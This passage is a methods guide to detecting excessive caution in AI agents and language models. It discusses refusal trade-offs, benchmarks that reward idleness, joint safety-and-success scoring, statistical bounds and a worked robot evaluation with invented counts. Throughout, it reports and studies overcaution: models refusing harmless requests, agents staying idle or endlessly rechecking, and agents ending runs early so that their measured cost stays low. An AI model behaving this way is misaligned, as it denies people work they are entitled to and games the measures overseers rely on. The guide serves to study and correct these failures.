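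Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models treats unhelpfulness as a real downside that is only sometimes justified. It suggests that the model imagine many different people sending the same message and choose the best reply for the whole group. Some requests are so dangerous that the model should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. The model can answer others even if most senders mean harm, because those senders could do little damage with the answer.

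Some over-refusal can be worth accepting when rare misuse would do great harm. Suppose an answer is worth one unit to each honest sender, and one sender in a million would use it to do harm. Answering is worthwhile only if that harm is below about a million units. Misusing instructions for opening a jammed lock would do far less harm than that, while misusing instructions for spreading a deadly disease would do more. Refusing to give the disease instructions turns away 999,999 honest people for each dangerous one, but this is not excessive caution if the model cannot tell them apart and has no safe partial answer to offer. Refusal is harder to justify when the developer can verify that the person asking is a professional.

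Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the model was more capable of cyberattacks. It openly accepted that the classifiers that screen the model's requests would block some benign uses, though they blocked fewer than Fable 5's classifiers had at launch. The same trade-off appears in the models' own refusals. On coding tests related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

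Defenders suffer much of this harm. In *The safety penalty*, a post on a security company's blog, Bianco (2026) argues that restrictive models hamper teams responding to live attacks, while their opponents face no such limits. A refusal in the middle of an attack can let the damage continue. Broad refusal is therefore harder to justify in cybersecurity than for biological weapons, where few people urgently need the dangerous details.

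## Testing an agent for too much caution

An agent can commit few violations because it is careful or because it is idle, so a tester has to compare it with other policies. The procedure below has five steps and works for robots and language models.

### Score a policy that does nothing

Before testing the agent, the tester should run the same test on a policy that always takes the null action. Under this policy, a robot would stand still, and a language model would return empty replies or refuse everything. If the policy matches the agent's safety score, the agent's score is no evidence of useful safety.

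Some published benchmarks reward doing nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and an agent passes them by leaving the records unchanged. An agent that returned empty replies therefore passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), at least seven of the 14 models listed for the airline tasks scored below 38%, including GPT-5 on its medium setting (30%). Those models may still have been more useful than the agent that returned empty replies, if they passed tasks that required action. Scoring the possible and impossible tasks separately would show whether they did.

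For a model that judges whether behaviour is safe, the equivalent of doing nothing is to call everything unsafe. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested this on R-Judge, which asks models to label records of agents' behaviour. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" scores

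F1 = 2π/(1 + π)

If 52.7% of records are unsafe, a model that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on safe records and its accuracy on unsafe records, avoids this problem because a model that always gives the same answer scores only 0.5.

In *BARC-Bench*, Li, Luu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 110 ordinary office requests that could go wrong, such as scheduling a meeting about a resignation that was still secret. An agent passes a task if it does nothing harmful in five attempts, and stopping to ask counts as safe. GPT-6 Astra passed 72.7% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 37.3%, while an agent that did nothing would pass them all. Li and colleagues chose this score deliberately. They mainly wanted to know how often agents cause harm, and they acknowledge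 that their main score doesn't measure task completion. The score is informative about agents that are trying to do the work, but training a model to maximize it would reward inactivity.

### Count safety and success in the same run

For each run, the tester should record both whether the agent completed the task and whether it violated the constraint, then count the runs with each of the four combinations of results. Separate completion and violation rates don't show how often the agent completed the task safely. For example, two agents could each complete the task in half their runs and avoid violations in half. One might avoid violations in every run where it completes the task, while the other commits a violation in each of those runs and is safe only when it does nothing.

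Ji and colleagues report average reward and average cost in separate columns. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) instead gives a web agent credit only for tasks it finishes without breaking any policy. The three agents tested finished 24.3% of tasks on average, but only 15.0% without a violation. Both caution and recklessness lower this score, so it doesn't distinguish them. The four counts would show that the agents finished 9.3% of tasks unsafely and left 75.7% unfinished.

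*NAVSIM* (2024), a driving benchmark, also combines safety and success scene by scene. *PlanWAM* (2026) gives the formula for its first version:

score = NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 5 EP + 2 C) / 12

NC falls if the car causes a collision, and DAC falls if it leaves the drivable area. The other terms measure time to a possible collision (TTC), progress (EP) and comfort (C). *S2Planner* (2026) warns against applying the formula to averages over the whole dataset, since that would hide how safety and progress relate within each scene. A collision lowers the whole score, but a car that never moved could still score 7/12, or about 58%, if it lost no points on the terms other than progress. So even a combined score should be compared with the score of an agent that does nothing.

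Separate results for each run also show rare disasters. In one comparison in *Saute RL*, an algorithm's average cost was only 1.02. At least 90% of its runs had no cost, but the worst 1% had a cost of 39 or more.

A change that looks safer can make an agent less useful and sometimes less safe. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) tested teams of four agents in which one agent acted on advice from the others. Hiding the advice cut the violation rate from 21.4% to 1.0%, but the agent also completed fewer permitted tasks. In other tasks, where the agent needed information in the advice to act safely, hiding it lowered the safe completion rate by 74.2 percentage points and raised the violation rate by 10 points.

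### Vary the limit

A test at one risk limit can't show whether a little more risk would make the agent much more useful. The tester should train the agent at several limits, with several training runs at each, and plot safe completions against measured risk. If the agent starts working once the limit rises slightly, the original limit was probably too tight. If it stays idle under a generous limit, something other than the limit is the cause. If violations rise but completions don't, the designer should keep the tighter limit.

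The plot should use measured risk because agents don't always respect their limits. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tried limits of 15, 25 and 35 on a simulated driving task, and the agents exceeded all three. Late in training, average cost was 42.5 with a limit of 15 and 43.8 with a limit of 25, so changing the limit hardly changed the behaviour. Two of the limits had only one training run each, too few to detect a small difference.

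Other settings can matter too. *CRAX* (2026) reports that the reward of one algorithm, P3O, on a reaching task ranged from 31.4 to 76.5 depending on its starting penalty weight. A tester should therefore try a few settings before concluding that the limit is the cause.

A language model usually has no numerical limit to vary, but its operator can change its instructions. One version might require permission for every change to a file, and another only for deletions.

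### Run a reference policy

An idle agent may have learned badly, or its safety limit may be impossible to meet while doing the task. To find out which, the tester needs a reference policy that already does the task, such as a person with a remote control or a simple hand-written program. If the reference stays within the limit, the agent's inactivity is unnecessary. If the reference exceeds the limit, the task may be impossible within that limit, though a better reference might still succeed.

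*HASARD* (2025), a benchmark based on the video game Doom, uses a human player as its reference because nobody knows the best score a safe policy could achieve. The best algorithm matched the human on only one task. However, the human could use all the game's actions, while the algorithm had a simplified set, so the algorithm may have been unable to match some of the human's performance. A fair reference needs to have the same sensors and controls as the agent.

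*NAVSIM* measures a car's progress against what a rule-based planner can achieve without crashing or leaving the road. According to *PlanWAM*, a later version also cancels a penalty if the human driver failed the same check in that scene. Both rules avoid penalizing a car for failing to do what may have been impossible. Zhu and colleagues similarly recommend using an automatic solver to show that a benchmark's tasks are possible, and reporting results for simple non-AI methods and trivial agents.

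### Watch what the agent does

The tester should also watch recordings of some runs for retreat, endless checking and interference with people. An agent that retreats may move away from the goal or end runs early. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) warns that agents may learn to end a run early, which keeps the measured cost low. The tester can detect this by recording the length of each run, and should count a run as a failure if it ends early with the task undone.

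For endless checking, *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) offers a simple measure: 1 minus the share of an agent's actions that are repetitive, averaged over tasks. An agent that repeats itself in 30 of 40 actions scores 0.25. An average can hide a single endless loop, so testers should also check the lowest scores. Some repetition is legitimate, such as refreshing a page while waiting for a reply.

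Interference is harder to detect because the people in a simulation may not react. *S2Planner* explains that other road users in *NAVSIM* follow their recorded paths for the four seconds of each test, whatever the car does. A car that blocked a junction would therefore delay nobody. To detect interference, a tester needs simulated people who respond, or a supervised trial with real people.

The tester should also check things the task gives the agent no reason to change, as Zhu and colleagues recommend. For the delivery robot, these include the door locks and how long people wait to get through. For an agent that works on a computer, they include other people's files and access rights.

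### How many clean runs are enough

A test without violations doesn't show that the risk is zero. If the true risk per run is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the exact formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. It gives these bounds:

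| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on risk |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Showing that the risk is below 0.001 takes 2,995 clean runs. A delivery robot that works 250 shifts a year would need about 12 years, so designers have to rely on simulations or on many robots at once.

Even a robot that is safe enough can easily fail such a test. If its true risk is 0.0005, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a violation. A longer test can allow a few violations. The upper bound on the risk is about 4.7/n after one violation in n runs and 6.3/n after two, so showing a risk below 0.001 would take about 4,750 runs with one violation or 6,300 with two. The tester should fix the number of runs in advance, because someone who keeps adding runs until the bound looks good will pass unsafe agents too often.

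These formulas also require independent runs. Zhu repeated each task five times per model and warns that the repeats are not independent samples of tasks. Suppose the delivery robot completes 100 clean shifts in each of 30 simulated buildings. If the danger comes mainly from a building's layout, the 3,000 shifts are closer to 30 independent samples, and up to 9.5% of buildings could still be dangerous.

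The bound covers only the harms the test can detect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm, as well as how many patients it followed and for how long. A robot whose sensors miss light bumps could complete 3,000 shifts with no recorded bumps while regularly bumping into people.

### A worked evaluation

Suppose a designer tests three trained delivery robots, A, B and C, none of which can control the doors. Each works 10,000 independent simulated shifts, and a shift counts as done if the robot makes at least five deliveries. The reference is a simple program that follows the slow route. Before the test, the designer sets two conditions for passing:

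- The 95% upper bound on collision risk must be below 0.002 per shift.
- The robot must safely complete at least 90% as many shifts as the reference.

These are the invented raw counts:

| Policy | Done, no collision | Done, collision | Not done, no collision | Not done, collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 9,999 | 1 |
| Reference | 9,690 | 6 | 300 | 4 |
| Robot A | 150 | 0 | 9,848 | 2 |
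| Robot B | 9,380 | 8 | 609 | 3 |
| Robot C | 9,790 | 85 | 110 | 15 |

They lead to these results:

| Policy | Collisions | Upper bound on risk | Shifts done safely | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 0.0005 | 0% | Comparison only |
| Reference | 10 | 0.0017 | 96.9% | The limit is achievable |
| Robot A | 2 | 0.0006 | 1.5% | Too cautious |
| Robot B | 11 | 0.0018 | 93.8% | Pass |
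| Robot C | 100 | 0.012 | 97.9% | Too risky |

Robot A had the fewest collisions of the three, but a parked robot had even fewer. The reference agent completed the task within the limit, so A's inactivity was unnecessary.

Robot C completed the most shifts safely because it had collisions in only 1% of its shifts. A score that gives credit only for safe completions can therefore favour a reckless agent when violations are rare but serious, so the designer has to apply the risk limit as a separate condition.

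Robot B meets both conditions, but it meets the risk condition only narrowly. With 13 collisions, its upper bound would have been 0.0021 and it would have failed. Failing would not have shown that the robot was unsafe, since its observed collision rate would still have been only 0.0013. The designer could then have planned a longer test.

Next, the designer retrains A with limits of 0.004 and 0.008, but the agent still completes fewer than 5% of its shifts. So a tight limit is not the main cause, and the designer should look for a fault in training.

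The designer also watches recordings of B and finds that people get past it without waiting. This check would matter more if B could control the doors, because a robot that locked everyone out would easily pass both conditions.

### From symptom to remedy

When a test shows too much caution, the designer can use the table below to decide what to try first. If the penalty weight is too high, *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* gives a rule for choosing a fixed weight, which is to take the one with the lowest violation rate among those whose reward is not clearly below the reward without a penalty. This rule gives usefulness priority over safety, so the designer still has to check that the agent meets its safety limit. On one navigation task, no tested weight satisfied the rule.

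A faulty cost critic can have a simpler fix. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* keeps its critic from predicting negative costs, to prevent the collapse in reward described earlier.

| Symptom | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is idle, and the reference exceeds the limit | The limit may be impossible to meet while doing the task | Look for a safer way to do the task, then reconsider the limit |
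| The agent is idle, and its penalty weight stays high | The penalty outweighs the task | Choose a lower weight, then recheck the risk |
| The agent retreats, and most updates are recovery steps | Recovery ignores reward | Require only part of the possible cost reduction at each update |
| The agent avoids a route that is safe when tried | It overestimates the route's cost | Make it try the route in simulation, then retrain the cost critic |
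| Learning stalls early, and the worst runs all score the same | The agent learns only from failures | Train on all runs first, then gradually focus on the worst |
| Reward collapses, and predicted costs are negative | The cost critic is faulty | Keep predicted costs from going below zero |
| The agent keeps checking finished work | Its objective rewards every gain in certainty | Define "certain enough" and limit the number of checks |
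| The robot freezes among people | It plans for every path they might take | Predict how people will respond, and approach slowly |
| A language model refuses harmless requests | Its training favours refusal over safe partial answers | Reward safe partial answers, and test with matched harmless requests |
| Risk is low and output is high, but people can't get past | The cost function omits obstruction | Add a separate cost for obstruction, with its own limit |
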